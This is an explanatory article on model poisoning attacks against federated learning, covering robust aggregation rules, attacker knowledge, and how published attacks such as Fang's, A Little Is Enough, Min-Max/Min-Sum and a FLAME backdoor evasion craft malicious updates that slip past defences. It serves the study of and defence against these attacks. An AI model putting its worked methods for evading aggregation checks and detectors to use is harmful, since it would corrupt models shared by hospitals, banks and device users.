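# Model poisoning attacks on federated learning when the aggregation rule is unknown or non-differentiable

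## Federated learning, robust aggregation and the attacker's knowledge

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared global model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples of its use: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

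Because the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. In a model poisoning attack, an attacker who controls some clients sends back false results to make the global model worse. The server can respond by merging the results with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, and the attacker can then try to craft false results that get past the rule. How easy that is depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the rule and the other clients.

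### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. In the notation of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, lightly adapted, a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current global model, a long vector of parameters w(t−1), to the clients or to a selection of them.
2. Each client i starts from w(t−1) and trains on its own data for one or more steps of stochastic gradient descent, ending with a local model wᵢ.
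3. The client returns its model update, gᵢ = wᵢ − w(t−1).
4. The server feeds the n updates into an aggregation rule, AR, and adds the outcome to the global model:

w(t) = w(t−1) + AR(g₁, …, gₙ)

A malicious client can influence the global model only through AR, so the choice of rule matters a lot.

Conventions vary between papers. Cao and colleagues multiply the aggregate by a global learning rate, which the equation above sets to 1. In some systems, clients send the whole local model, which is equivalent because the server can subtract w(t−1) itself. Other papers, such as *FLDetector* (2022), which is about detecting malicious clients, use g for a gradient. A gradient points towards higher loss, so the server has to subtract it. The formula for a malicious update can therefore have opposite signs in two papers that describe the same attack.

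Honest updates differ partly because of chance in training, but usually more because clients hold different kinds of data. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). FEMNIST, a common test dataset of handwritten characters, is naturally non-IID because each of its 3,400 clients holds one person's handwriting. With other datasets, experimenters have to create the imbalance. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter (0.5 in its tests) sets how uneven the mixes are. An unusual update is weaker evidence of an attack when honest updates vary more.

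Federated learning has two main settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are a few thousand to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks only a small fraction of them for each round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, and all of them take part in every round.

With partial participation, the number of malicious clients varies from round to round. In one FEMNIST experiment, the server draws 60 of 3,400 clients per round. If a fifth of all clients are malicious, a round contains 12 of them on average, but anything from 6 to 18 would not be unusual. If only one client in a thousand is malicious, about 94% of rounds contain none, and in those rounds the attacker neither sends an update nor receives the current global model.

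### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client can be a real client that the attacker has taken over, called a compromised client, or a fake client that the attacker has added to the system. A compromised client has genuine training data, but a fake client may have none, in which case the attacker can't use it for any attack that begins with honest training.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, for example by flipping its labels, and lets the normal training software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Cao and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because the attacker can train on poisoned data and send the resulting update. The reverse is not true, because many updates could not result from any dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x,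 y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No data will produce a gradient of 7, but a model poisoner can send one. Model poisoning requires the attacker to control the software on the device as well as the data.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular inputs and work normally otherwise. The best-known kind is the backdoor, where a trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car's model classify the sign as a speed limit sign. An untargeted attack raises the error on inputs in general. Most attacks on hidden or non-differentiable aggregation rules are untargeted.

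The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its attack impact, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, define as

attack impact = A − A*

where A is the accuracy of the best global model over all rounds without the attack, and A* is the accuracy under the attack. If a model would have reached 85% and reaches 78%, the attack impact is 7 percentage points. Papers that report error rates allow the same subtraction the other way round. A drop of a few points may sound minor, but Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a service provider could easily miss it, having no way of knowing that 85% was ever achievable.

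### Aggregation rules and detectors

Most of the literature on attacks focuses on a few aggregation rules. Below, n is the number of updates in a round and m is how many of them are malicious.

**FedAvg**, or federated averaging, takes the mean of the updates, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

AR(g₁, …, gₙ) = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / N) · gᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the number of training examples on client i and N is the total. Clients can lie about the size of their datasets, so many papers give them equal weights. FedAvg accepts every update, so one malicious client can take control of the aggregate. With equal weights, client 1 can make the mean exactly equal any vector v by sending n·v − (g₂ + … + gₙ). This requires knowing the other updates, but a client that only wants to do damage can send any sufficiently large vector. Even so, averaging was the only rule in practical use as of 2021, according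 to Shejwalkar and colleagues.

A robust aggregation rule is designed to limit this influence. Researchers often call such rules "Byzantine-robust", after a term from distributed computing for components that fail in arbitrary ways.

**Coordinate-wise median** takes the median of the n values the clients sent for each parameter. **Trimmed mean** sorts the n values for each parameter, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2k. For the protection to hold, k must be at least m and less than n/2. Suppose five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 for some parameter. The plain mean is 10.16, the median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean with k = 1 is about 0.23. Both rules discount values that are extreme for their own coordinate, but neither evaluates the update as a whole, so an update can be slightly off in every coordinate without any single value standing out.

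**Krum** compares whole updates. Each one receives a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours:

sᵢ = Σ ‖gⱼ − gᵢ‖², summed over the n − m − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. **Multi-Krum** averages several low-scoring updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has chosen c updates with n − c > 2m + 2. Zhang and colleagues score the updates once and select those with the lowest scores. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, Krum scores each update against its 38 nearest neighbours, and the repeated version of Multi-Krum averages at most 27 updates.

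Both rules treat updates that are far from the others as suspicious, which lowers accuracy when client data is non-IID. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the data spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Without an attack, accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 86.2% with Multi-Krum, but only 46.9% with Krum. Attack impact, measured as the drop in accuracy, depends on this starting point. An attack that reduces the model to random guessing, or 10% accuracy, has an impact of about 77 points against averaging and 37 against Krum, though the final model is equally useless in both cases.

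**Norm bounding**, or norm clipping, looks only at length. The server fixes a threshold τ, shrinks any update longer than τ to length τ, and averages:

AR(g₁, …, gₙ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ‖)

A client can still push in whatever direction it likes, but only so far in one round.

**FLTrust** gives the server a reference of its own. Cao and colleagues have the server collect a small clean dataset, of around 100 examples, and compute its own update g₀ from it in every round. Each client's update then gets a trust score based on the cosine of the angle between it and g₀, with negative values set to zero:

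TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

AR(g₁, …, gₙ) = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ, divided by Σᵢ TSᵢ

Multiplying each update gᵢ by ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the server's own update g₀, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging a malicious update. This also lengthens short updates, on the assumption that they are more likely to be honest. An update's weight depends on its direction and is zero if the angle between it and g₀ is 90° or more.

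**FLAME** (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these ideas. The server clusters the clients' models by cosine distance using HDBSCAN, which must find one cluster containing more than half of them, and drops every model outside it. It then computes the median length of all n updates, shortens any longer remaining update to that median, averages the results, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the median. The server therefore removes a client for an unusual direction but only shortens an update that is too long. Nguyen and colleagues designed the method against backdoors and regarded untargeted attacks as the easier problem, but Zhang and colleagues also run it against untargeted attacks.

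Unlike all of these, **FLDetector** uses each client's history. The server predicts each client's next update from past rounds and measures how far the actual update departs from the prediction. It averages this mismatch over a window of recent rounds and uses k-means clustering to separate clients with high averages from the rest. An update that is inconsistent with its sender's history can therefore count against the sender even if it resembles the other updates in its round. FLDetector only removes clients, and the server then aggregates the remaining updates with a robust rule. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes detection-based defences, which try to identify and expel malicious clients, from prevention-based defences, which leave them in the system and try to limit their effect.

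### What the attacker knows

Surveys often grade attackers by overall knowledge. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses null, partial and complete. That scale is too coarse for attacks on hidden rules, because "partial" can mean quite different things. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they see the updates that honest clients send and whether they know the aggregation rule. The four combinations give the first four rows of the table below. The last row is the weakest attacker in *XFED* (2026), where the malicious clients cannot share information with one another.

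| Attacker | Global model | Data on its own clients | Honest clients' updates | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows the rule | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sees honest updates | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Knows neither | yes | yes | no | no |
| Knows neither, and its clients work alone | yes | each client sees only its own | no | no |

Every entry in the first column is "yes" because the server sends the global model to the clients it selects. In a cross-device system, the attacker receives the model only in rounds when the server selects a malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that using the finished app doesn't provide the same access, since the model that serves users on a device is different from the one in training.

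Unlike a rule-specific attack, a rule-agnostic attack does not require knowledge of the aggregation rule, but several attacks described as rule-agnostic still require the attacker to see the honest clients' updates. A Little Is Enough, an early example, takes the average of the honest updates and shifts each coordinate by a small multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation. It needs no information about the rule, but as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observe, it assumes complete knowledge of the honest updates. Their own rule-agnostic attacks have versions with and without access to these updates, and they report the version with access as an upper bound on the damage.

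Access to honest updates looks harder to defend as an assumption than knowledge of the aggregation rule. The rule is a single fact about the server, which an attacker might learn from a leak or documentation, or simply guess. An attacker can also know the rule without knowing its settings, such as τ or k. Honest updates are new in every round and pass between the server and clients that the attacker does not control. Shejwalkar and colleagues accordingly assume that their model poisoner knows the rule, but dismiss access to every client's data as impractical in production systems.

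An attacker who cannot see honest updates can still approximate them. The standard method is to train honestly on the compromised clients' data and treat the resulting updates as a sample of the other clients' updates. The sample should be decent with 20 compromised clients and similar data across all clients, but it could be badly off with two compromised clients and strongly non-IID data. An attacker whose clients are all fake may have no data to train on.

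## Why a hidden or non-differentiable rule blocks direct optimisation

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible in a single round has an optimisation problem to solve. Let clients 1 to m be malicious, and let them send g′₁, …, g′ₘ in place of honest updates. The attacker would like to

maximise L(w(t)) by choosing g′₁, …, g′ₘ

subject to w(t) = w(t−1) + AR(g′₁, …, g′ₘ, gₘ₊₁, …, gₙ)

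where L is the global model's loss, the measure of error that honest training reduces. Without the constraint the problem would be trivial, since there are plenty of terrible models to choose from. The constraint limits the attacker to models that the aggregation rule would actually produce from m false updates and n − m honest ones.

### The missing derivative

The standard way to attack a problem like this is gradient ascent: start from some false update, work out which small change to it would raise the loss fastest, make that change and repeat. The chain rule splits the gradient that the attacker needs into two factors:

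∂L/∂g′ᵢ = Jᵢᵀ · ∇L(w(t)), where Jᵢ = ∂AR/∂g′ᵢ

The factor ∇L(w(t)) describes how the loss responds to a change in the global model. The attacker can estimate it on the malicious clients' own data, using the same software as honest training. The factor Jᵢ describes how the aggregate responds to a change in client i's update. It is a d × d matrix for a model with d parameters, and computing it requires differentiating the aggregation rule.

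With FedAvg and equal weights, Jᵢ is the identity matrix divided by n, so the attacker pushes every false update in whatever direction raises the loss. With a robust rule, Jᵢ may be zero or may not exist, and with a hidden rule the attacker cannot compute it.

The attacker usually approximates the loss too, but that is manageable, whereas Jᵢ has no equally obvious substitute. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which clients add privacy noise to what they send. Its attacker maximises the loss of the aggregated model when it can see the honest clients' reports. When it doesn't know how many honest clients there are, it maximises the loss on each malicious client's own data. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), an early paper on targeted attacks, the attacker similarly optimises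 over an estimate of the next global model.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 1, 2, 3.1 and 4.3. The fifth is malicious and sends x, aiming to make the aggregate as high as possible. Krum, assuming one malicious client, scores each value by its distances from its two nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score.

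| Malicious value x | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.58 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 22.08 | 3.1 | 2 |

The mean rises by 0.2 for every unit increase in x, without limit. The median equals x when x is between 2 and 3.1, but stays at 2 for smaller x and at 3.1 for larger x.

Krum's output jumps from 4.3 to 2 as x increases past about 5.18. For x between 4.3 and about 5.18, Krum returns the honest value 4.3 because x is close enough to make 4.3 look well supported. In this range, the score of 4.3 is 1.2² + (x − 4.3)², and the score of the main alternative, 2, is 1² + 1.1² = 2.21. The two scores are equal when (x − 4.3)² = 0.77, or x ≈ 5.18.

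The flat stretches and the jump cause different problems. An attacker who starts at x = 0 against the median finds a derivative of zero, so gradient ascent stops immediately and leaves the aggregate at 2, even though any x above 3.1 would raise it to 3.1. The derivative is also zero at x = 100, but there the aggregate is already at its maximum. The attacker can't distinguish these two situations from the gradient alone, but can by trying larger steps. Because the median is continuous, a small error in x never changes the aggregate by much.

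Near Krum's jump, a small error in x can change the aggregate sharply, from 4.3 at x = 5.17 to 2 at x = 5.19. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attacker cannot use it to tell that the jump is near. The jump's position also depends on the honest values, which the attacker may know only roughly.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe robust aggregation rules as "generally not differentiable", which is right in practice but slightly imprecise. The median in the example is differentiable except at two points, but the problem is that its derivative is often zero. In many dimensions, the median's matrix Jᵢ has a 1 on the diagonal for each parameter where client i holds the middle value, and zeros elsewhere. Krum's Jᵢ is the identity matrix if the server selects client i and zero if it doesn't. Norm bounding and FLTrust have useful gradients over most of their range, although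 for FLTrust the attacker would need the server's private reference update g₀.

### Searching a rule versus not knowing it

An attacker who knows the rule can run it even if it has no useful gradient. Against Krum in the example, the attacker could try x = 8 and get 2, halve it to 4 and get 4, and then try values in between until they found that the aggregate peaks at 4.3. The attacker does this on their own machine before sending anything to the server, but needs the honest updates or an approximation of them.

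An attacker who does not know the rule cannot run this simulation. In the table, sending 100 is by far the best choice against the mean and as good as any against the median, but worse than sending 4 or 5 against Krum. Sending 5 does well against both robust rules, but the attacker can only find that out by computing both. Non-differentiability prevents the attacker from using one method of solving the optimisation problem. When the rule is hidden, the attacker does not know part of the problem itself and cannot tell what any candidate update would achieve, even if the rule is smooth.

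Searching has its own difficulty, which is size. A model may have millions of parameters, and nobody can try out values for each of them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr get around this by fixing the direction of the attack in advance and searching only for its length. Every malicious client sends

g′ = ḡ + γ·p

where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows, p is the perturbation direction and γ is the scaling factor. The attacker then looks for the γ that moves the server's aggregate as far as possible from ḡ. A problem with millions of unknowns has become a problem with one.

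The drawback is that someone has to choose p. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try reversing the mean honest update, its signs, and the standard deviations of the honest updates. The choice can determine whether the attack works. Against Krum, reversing the mean reduced a model for Purchase, a 100-class dataset, to random guessing, but it made the global model more accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

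In a later attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker runs gradient ascent on a malicious client's copy of the model to raise its loss on honest data, and uses the resulting change as the direction. The attacker then scales this change by a range of factors, runs the known rule on each result, and keeps the factor that moves the aggregate furthest. This method uses ∇L from the chain rule, which the attacker can compute, and replaces Jᵢ with trial and error. To attack a different rule, the attacker swaps in that rule's code.

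### The Fang attack

The best-known attack on known robust rules comes from Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. They drop the loss from the objective altogether. Let w be the global model that the server would compute without an attack, w′ the model it computes under attack, and s a vector with an entry of +1 for each parameter that would have increased this round and −1 for each that would have decreased. The attacker solves

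maximise sᵀ(w − w′)

subject to w′ being the output of the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues call this directed deviation. The attacker tries to drag every parameter back against the way it was heading, in the hope that the damage builds up over many rounds.

The direction s matters against some aggregation rules. An undirected version of the attack ignores s and maximises the total distance between w and w′. With full knowledge of the honest models, on MNIST with a logistic regression model, the undirected attack gave an error rate of 87% against Krum, compared with 80% for the directed one. Against trimmed mean, the undirected attack gave 10% and the directed attack 52%. Against the median, the rates were 12% and 29%. Error without any attack was 12% to 14%, so the undirected attack did not raise the error under the two coordinate-wise rules. A likely reason is that some of its deviations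 point the same way as honest training and improve the model.

**Krum.** Because Krum returns a single client's model, the attacker's task is to get a malicious one selected. Fang and colleagues restrict the malicious model to the form

w′₁ = w(t−1) − λ·s

so that λ, the scaling factor, is the only unknown. They then take these steps:

1. Assume for the moment that all m malicious clients send the same model. Copies at distance zero from each other make good neighbours. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model against its 78 nearest neighbours, and a malicious model gets 19 of those for free. It needs to be reasonably close to only 59 honest models.
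2. Compute an upper limit for λ from the distances between the honest models and their distances from w(t−1). Above this limit Krum cannot select w′₁.
3. Run Krum with λ at the limit. If it doesn't select w′₁, halve λ and try again, giving up if λ falls below 0.00001.
4. Send w′₁ from one client and slightly different models from the others, each within a small distance of w′₁, so that the server doesn't receive identical copies.

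An attacker that can't see the honest models estimates s from the average of the models it has trained honestly on its own clients. It then searches for a λ at which Krum would select the malicious model from a pool that also contains those honestly trained models. If no λ works, it adds copies of the malicious model to the pool. In a test with trimmed mean on MNIST, the estimate of s was correct for 72% of parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100, compared with 50% for random guessing.

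**Trimmed mean and median** treat each parameter separately, so the attack does too, and it needs no search. Malicious clients send values above the largest honest one if the parameter was about to decrease, and below the smallest if it was about to increase. Fang and colleagues show that this is the best possible attack on trimmed mean for their objective. Moving the values further outside the honest range doesn't change the aggregate, just as 5 and 100 have the same effect on the median in the example above, so the attacker stays close to the range to avoid standing out. If it can't see the honest values, it assumes they follow a bell curve and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean of its own clients.

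Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, on moderately non-IID data. Without access to the honest models, the attack raised the final error rate of a neural network on MNIST from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. Sending random noise instead of crafted models had almost no effect on the error rate. Attack impact is normally measured on the best model from any round. When the server kept that model, the error under attack was 69% for Krum, 12% for trimmed mean and 11% for the median, so the attack on the median added about 5 percentage points rather than 22.

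The search over λ can also miss a stronger attack because it stops at the first value that Krum accepts, which could be little more than half of the largest acceptable one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr increase the value again from that point in ever smaller steps to locate the largest acceptable one, and they start from the mean honest update instead of the previous global model. On MNIST with IID data and access to the honest updates, their attack had an impact of 33.9 points against Krum, compared with 20.5 for the Fang attack. Against trimmed mean, the figures were 11.0 and 1.2. They explain the Fang attack's weak results by saying that it does well on the kind of artificially uneven data that Fang and colleagues created but poorly on IID or highly imbalanced data.

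All of this applies beyond the rules that Fang and colleagues chose. Cao and colleagues describe the objective as general to all aggregation rules, and they insert their own rule, FLTrust, to test it against an attacker who knows about it.

### Building the attack for the wrong rule

When the rule is unknown, Fang and colleagues have the attacker assume one. To measure the effect of a wrong assumption, they built the attack for one rule and used it on others. They again used MNIST, this time with logistic regression and without giving the attacker access to the honest models. The table gives the resulting error rates.

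| Attack built for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

If the server uses Krum, an attack designed for Krum adds 56 points of error, while one designed for trimmed mean adds none. If the server uses trimmed mean, an attack designed for Krum adds 3 points, compared with 13 for one designed for trimmed mean.

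The asymmetry is consistent with how the two attacks work. The trimmed mean attack puts every parameter outside the range of honest values. Each value is only slightly outside, but the differences add up over thousands of parameters. Krum compares distances between whole models, so it rejects the resulting model. The Krum attack produces a model close enough to the honest ones to be selected. Such a model will have some effect on the aggregate under a coordinate-wise rule, but there is no reason to expect it to determine the whole result, as it does under Krum.

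The attack transfers better between related rules. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a form of trimmed mean to the selected models, and the attack built for Krum raised its error from 14% to 36%. In a separate test on a smaller sample of MNIST, the attack built for trimmed mean raised the error of plain averaging from 10% to 54%.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that without knowledge of the rule, Fang's attacks "have no noticeable impact". That is harsher than the original results, where both mismatched attacks added at least 5 points against the median. But those results come from one simple model on one easy dataset with a fifth of the clients compromised, and even there a wrong guess removed most of the damage in the cases involving Krum. Picking a rule at random, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the fallback in their benchmark, would therefore be risky for an attacker.

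### Newer rules, same approach

Several robust rules have appeared since the Fang attack, partly in response to it and its successors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Poisoning Defenses to Federated Learning*, attack five of them: FLAME, FLDetector, a momentum-based rule called MDAM, and Centered Clipping with and without an extra step that averages clients in random groups first. They observe that all of these work by clipping updates that are too long, filtering out updates that are too unusual, or both. The attacker can therefore forget about the aggregate and concentrate on getting past the check:

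maximise dist(g′ᵢ, gⱼ)

subject to dist(g′ᵢ, gⱼ) ≤ threshold, for every malicious client i and honest client j

The distance measure and the threshold depend on the rule, and once again a single scaling factor γ is the only unknown.

Against FLAME, for example, the attacker wants to plant a backdoor and starts with an update gᵖ that would do so. It first keeps the update short enough to avoid clipping. It then turns it towards an honest reference update gᵇ by computing

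u = gᵖ + γ·(gᵇ − gᵖ)

and rescaling u to the length of gᵖ. With γ = 0 the update is fully malicious, and with γ = 1 it points in the honest direction. The attacker wants to turn it no further than it has to, and the test is that its largest cosine distance from any honest update must not exceed the largest cosine distance between two honest updates.

The output of FLAME's clustering step has no convenient formula, and Yang and colleagues replace that step with a simple condition that an update inside the honest cluster should satisfy. FLAME does not test this condition itself. So even when the rule is known, a substitute can be easier to work with than an exact simulation. This substitute requires the honest updates, which the attacker can see in this version of the attack.

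Yang and colleagues report that the untargeted attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fails completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, while their own backdoor attacks succeed. The attacks have different aims, so the comparison doesn't show that an untargeted attack built for these rules would work. Yang and colleagues offer no attack tailored to FLDetector, and instead use one that requires no knowledge of the rule or the honest updates. FLDetector judges a client on its behaviour over many rounds, which is hard to express as a condition on a single update.

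### What can stand in for the missing rule

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule (AR) must replace it with something else in the original optimisation problem. The attacker can guess a rule and leave the rest of the problem unchanged, but risks solving the wrong problem. Alternatively, the attacker can replace the rule with a distance limit, which requires only that the malicious update be no more of an outlier than honest updates are, assuming that most robust rules would then accept it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks use such a limit, and Yang and colleagues use a very similar condition for FLAME.

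The attacker can also pick one direction and push the model along it throughout training, relying on small effects to add up instead of finding the best update for each round.

An attacker with no honest updates and no data of its own can use past global models to estimate what the honest clients will send next, because those models contain information about how training is going. These estimates don't reveal the aggregation rule, but they provide the baseline needed for any test of whether an update looks normal.

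Finally, the attacker can use feedback. The difference between two successive global models, w(t) − w(t−1), is the hidden rule's output for the updates the server just received, including the malicious ones. Each round in which the attacker receives both models therefore gives it one real evaluation of the function it can't simulate, and attacks such as covert model poisoning use the result to adjust the next update. In the one-parameter example, an attacker who sent 6 and saw the model move by 2 would have good reason to send a smaller value next time. However, the honest values would then be new and unknown, because the other clients would have trained again.

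## Replacing the rule with a limit on distance from honest updates

An attacker who replaces the unknown rule with a distance limit has a simpler problem to solve:

maximise the harm done by g′

subject to g′ looking no more unusual than an honest update

The attacker needs only a sample of honest updates to check whether a malicious update stays within the distance limit. But they can't verify that the server's rule accepts every update within that limit, so this kind of attack has to assume it does. Published attacks differ in how they measure distance from honest updates and in how strictly they enforce the limit.

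### A set number of standard deviations

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, set the limit separately for each parameter. Every malicious client sends

g′ⱼ = μⱼ + z·σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values of parameter j. To choose z, the attacker assumes that honest values follow a bell curve and works out how far the malicious value can move while a few honest values probably still lie beyond it. If there are enough of these, the malicious value becomes the median. The attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m of them, and sets z to the point that has a share (n − s)/n of the bell curve below it. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 2, the share is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

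The shift is small in any one parameter, but the CIFAR-10 network in the experiments has about a million parameters. That network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients shift a parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.36 standard deviations, whereas Krum may return the malicious update unchanged.

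For 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula gives a z of about 0.6, but in these experiments Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 on MNIST with 12 malicious clients and 1 on CIFAR-10 with slightly fewer. The robust rules still failed to stop the attack, so the formula seems to understate how far an attacker can move from the honest updates.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify this attack as one that needs all the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues present it as needing only the malicious clients' data, because with identically distributed data those clients can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ across all clients. Both descriptions are fair in their own setting, since the estimate gets worse as client data becomes less alike.

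In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), one reviewer played devil's advocate and asked whether the main message was a tautology, that defences fail when their assumptions fail. The assumption here is that honest updates vary little. The complaint about novelty is reasonable, but it also identifies what every attack in this family depends on, since a false update can deviate further without standing out when honest updates differ more from one another.

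### Min-Max and Min-Sum

The attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measure distance between whole updates. Every malicious client again sends g′ = ḡ + γ·p, where ḡ is the honest mean, γ is a scaling factor, and p is a perturbation direction. The attacker looks for the largest γ that satisfies a distance constraint, which has two versions.

**Min-Max** requires that the malicious update be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

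maxᵢ ‖g′ − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

**Min-Sum** adds up squared distances instead. The total for the malicious update must not exceed the total for the worst-placed honest update:

Σᵢ ‖g′ − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

To find γ, the attacker starts from a large value, moves down if the constraint fails and up if it holds, and halves the step each time until it is negligible. This works because the values of γ that satisfy either constraint form an unbroken range starting at zero.

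Min-Sum doesn't strictly need the search. The sum of squared distances from any point to n updates equals n times its squared distance from their mean, plus a constant. The constant appears on both sides of the constraint and cancels, which leaves

γ·‖p‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖

Min-Sum places the malicious update in the attacker's chosen direction, exactly as far from the honest mean as the furthest honest update, so one honest outlier is enough to loosen the limit considerably.

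Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions:

- the **inverse unit vector**, −ḡ/‖ḡ‖, which points directly against the mean honest update;
- the **inverse sign**, −sign(ḡ), which pushes every parameter by the same amount against the way it was heading;
- the **inverse standard deviation**, −σ, which pushes each parameter in proportion to how much the honest clients disagree about it.

The third direction is that of A Little Is Enough with the sign reversed, so the two attacks can be compared directly. With this direction, Min-Sum always permits a γ of at least about 1, or one standard deviation in every parameter, because of how standard deviations relate to distances from the mean. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the formula of Baruch and colleagues gives 0.47 standard deviations. This partly explains why Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find the older attack's perturbations too small.

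No single direction works best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, an attack built for that rule had an impact of 36.8 points with the inverse standard deviation, 16.3 with the inverse sign and 14.2 with the inverse unit vector. On Purchase, the inverse unit vector worked best against all the main rules, and on MNIST the inverse sign usually did. The inverse standard deviation's success is a little surprising because it does not depend on the direction in which training is moving the model. It may work because all its entries have the same sign, so it pushes every parameter the same way in every round and the effect accumulates.

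The attacker has to choose a direction before seeing any results. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that an attacker with 20 clients simulate a small federated system on those clients' data, attack it under several known rules, and pick the direction that does the most damage under the largest number of them. In their tests, the best direction in the simulation was also the best in the real system. The rule-agnostic attacks therefore do use some knowledge of rules, though only of rules in general. If the server used a rule unlike any of those simulated, the attacker would be guessing which direction to choose.

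### Two worked examples

Suppose three honest clients send the two-parameter updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.2). The mean is (1, 0), so the inverse unit vector is (−1, 0) and the malicious update is (1 − γ, 0). The two most distant honest updates are the second and third, which are √0.32 ≈ 0.57 apart. As γ grows, the malicious update moves away from (1.2, −0.2) fastest, so that is the distance to watch:

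(0.2 + γ)² + 0.2² ≤ 0.32, which gives γ ≤ 0.33

The malicious update is (0.67, 0). It points the same way as the honest mean but is shorter, so a server that adopted it outright would still make progress, but more slowly.

Now suppose the honest updates are (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2). The mean is again (1, 0), but the clients disagree strongly about the second parameter, and the largest honest distance is 4. The malicious update is equally far from (1, 2) and (1, −2), so the constraint becomes

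γ² + 2² ≤ 4², which gives γ ≤ √12 ≈ 3.46

This time the malicious update is (−2.46, 0), which points backwards and is more than twice as long as the mean. Min-Sum gives the same pattern with smaller numbers.

| Honest updates | Constraint | Largest γ | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (1.2, −0.2) | Min-Max | 0.33 | (0.67, 0) |
| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (1.2, −0.2) | Min-Sum | 0.28 | (0.72, 0) |
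| (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2) | Min-Max | 3.46 | (−2.46, 0) |
| (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2) | Min-Sum | 2 | (−1, 0) |

The honest updates have the same mean in both examples, but their spread relative to the length of that mean differs. With the inverse unit vector, the malicious update reverses direction only if γ exceeds ‖ḡ‖. Under Min-Sum, that happens when at least one honest update is further from the mean than the mean is from zero. In the second example, the honest updates differ only in the second parameter, but the attacker uses the whole allowed distance to change the first, because the limit applies to total distance regardless of which parameters the honest updates differ in.

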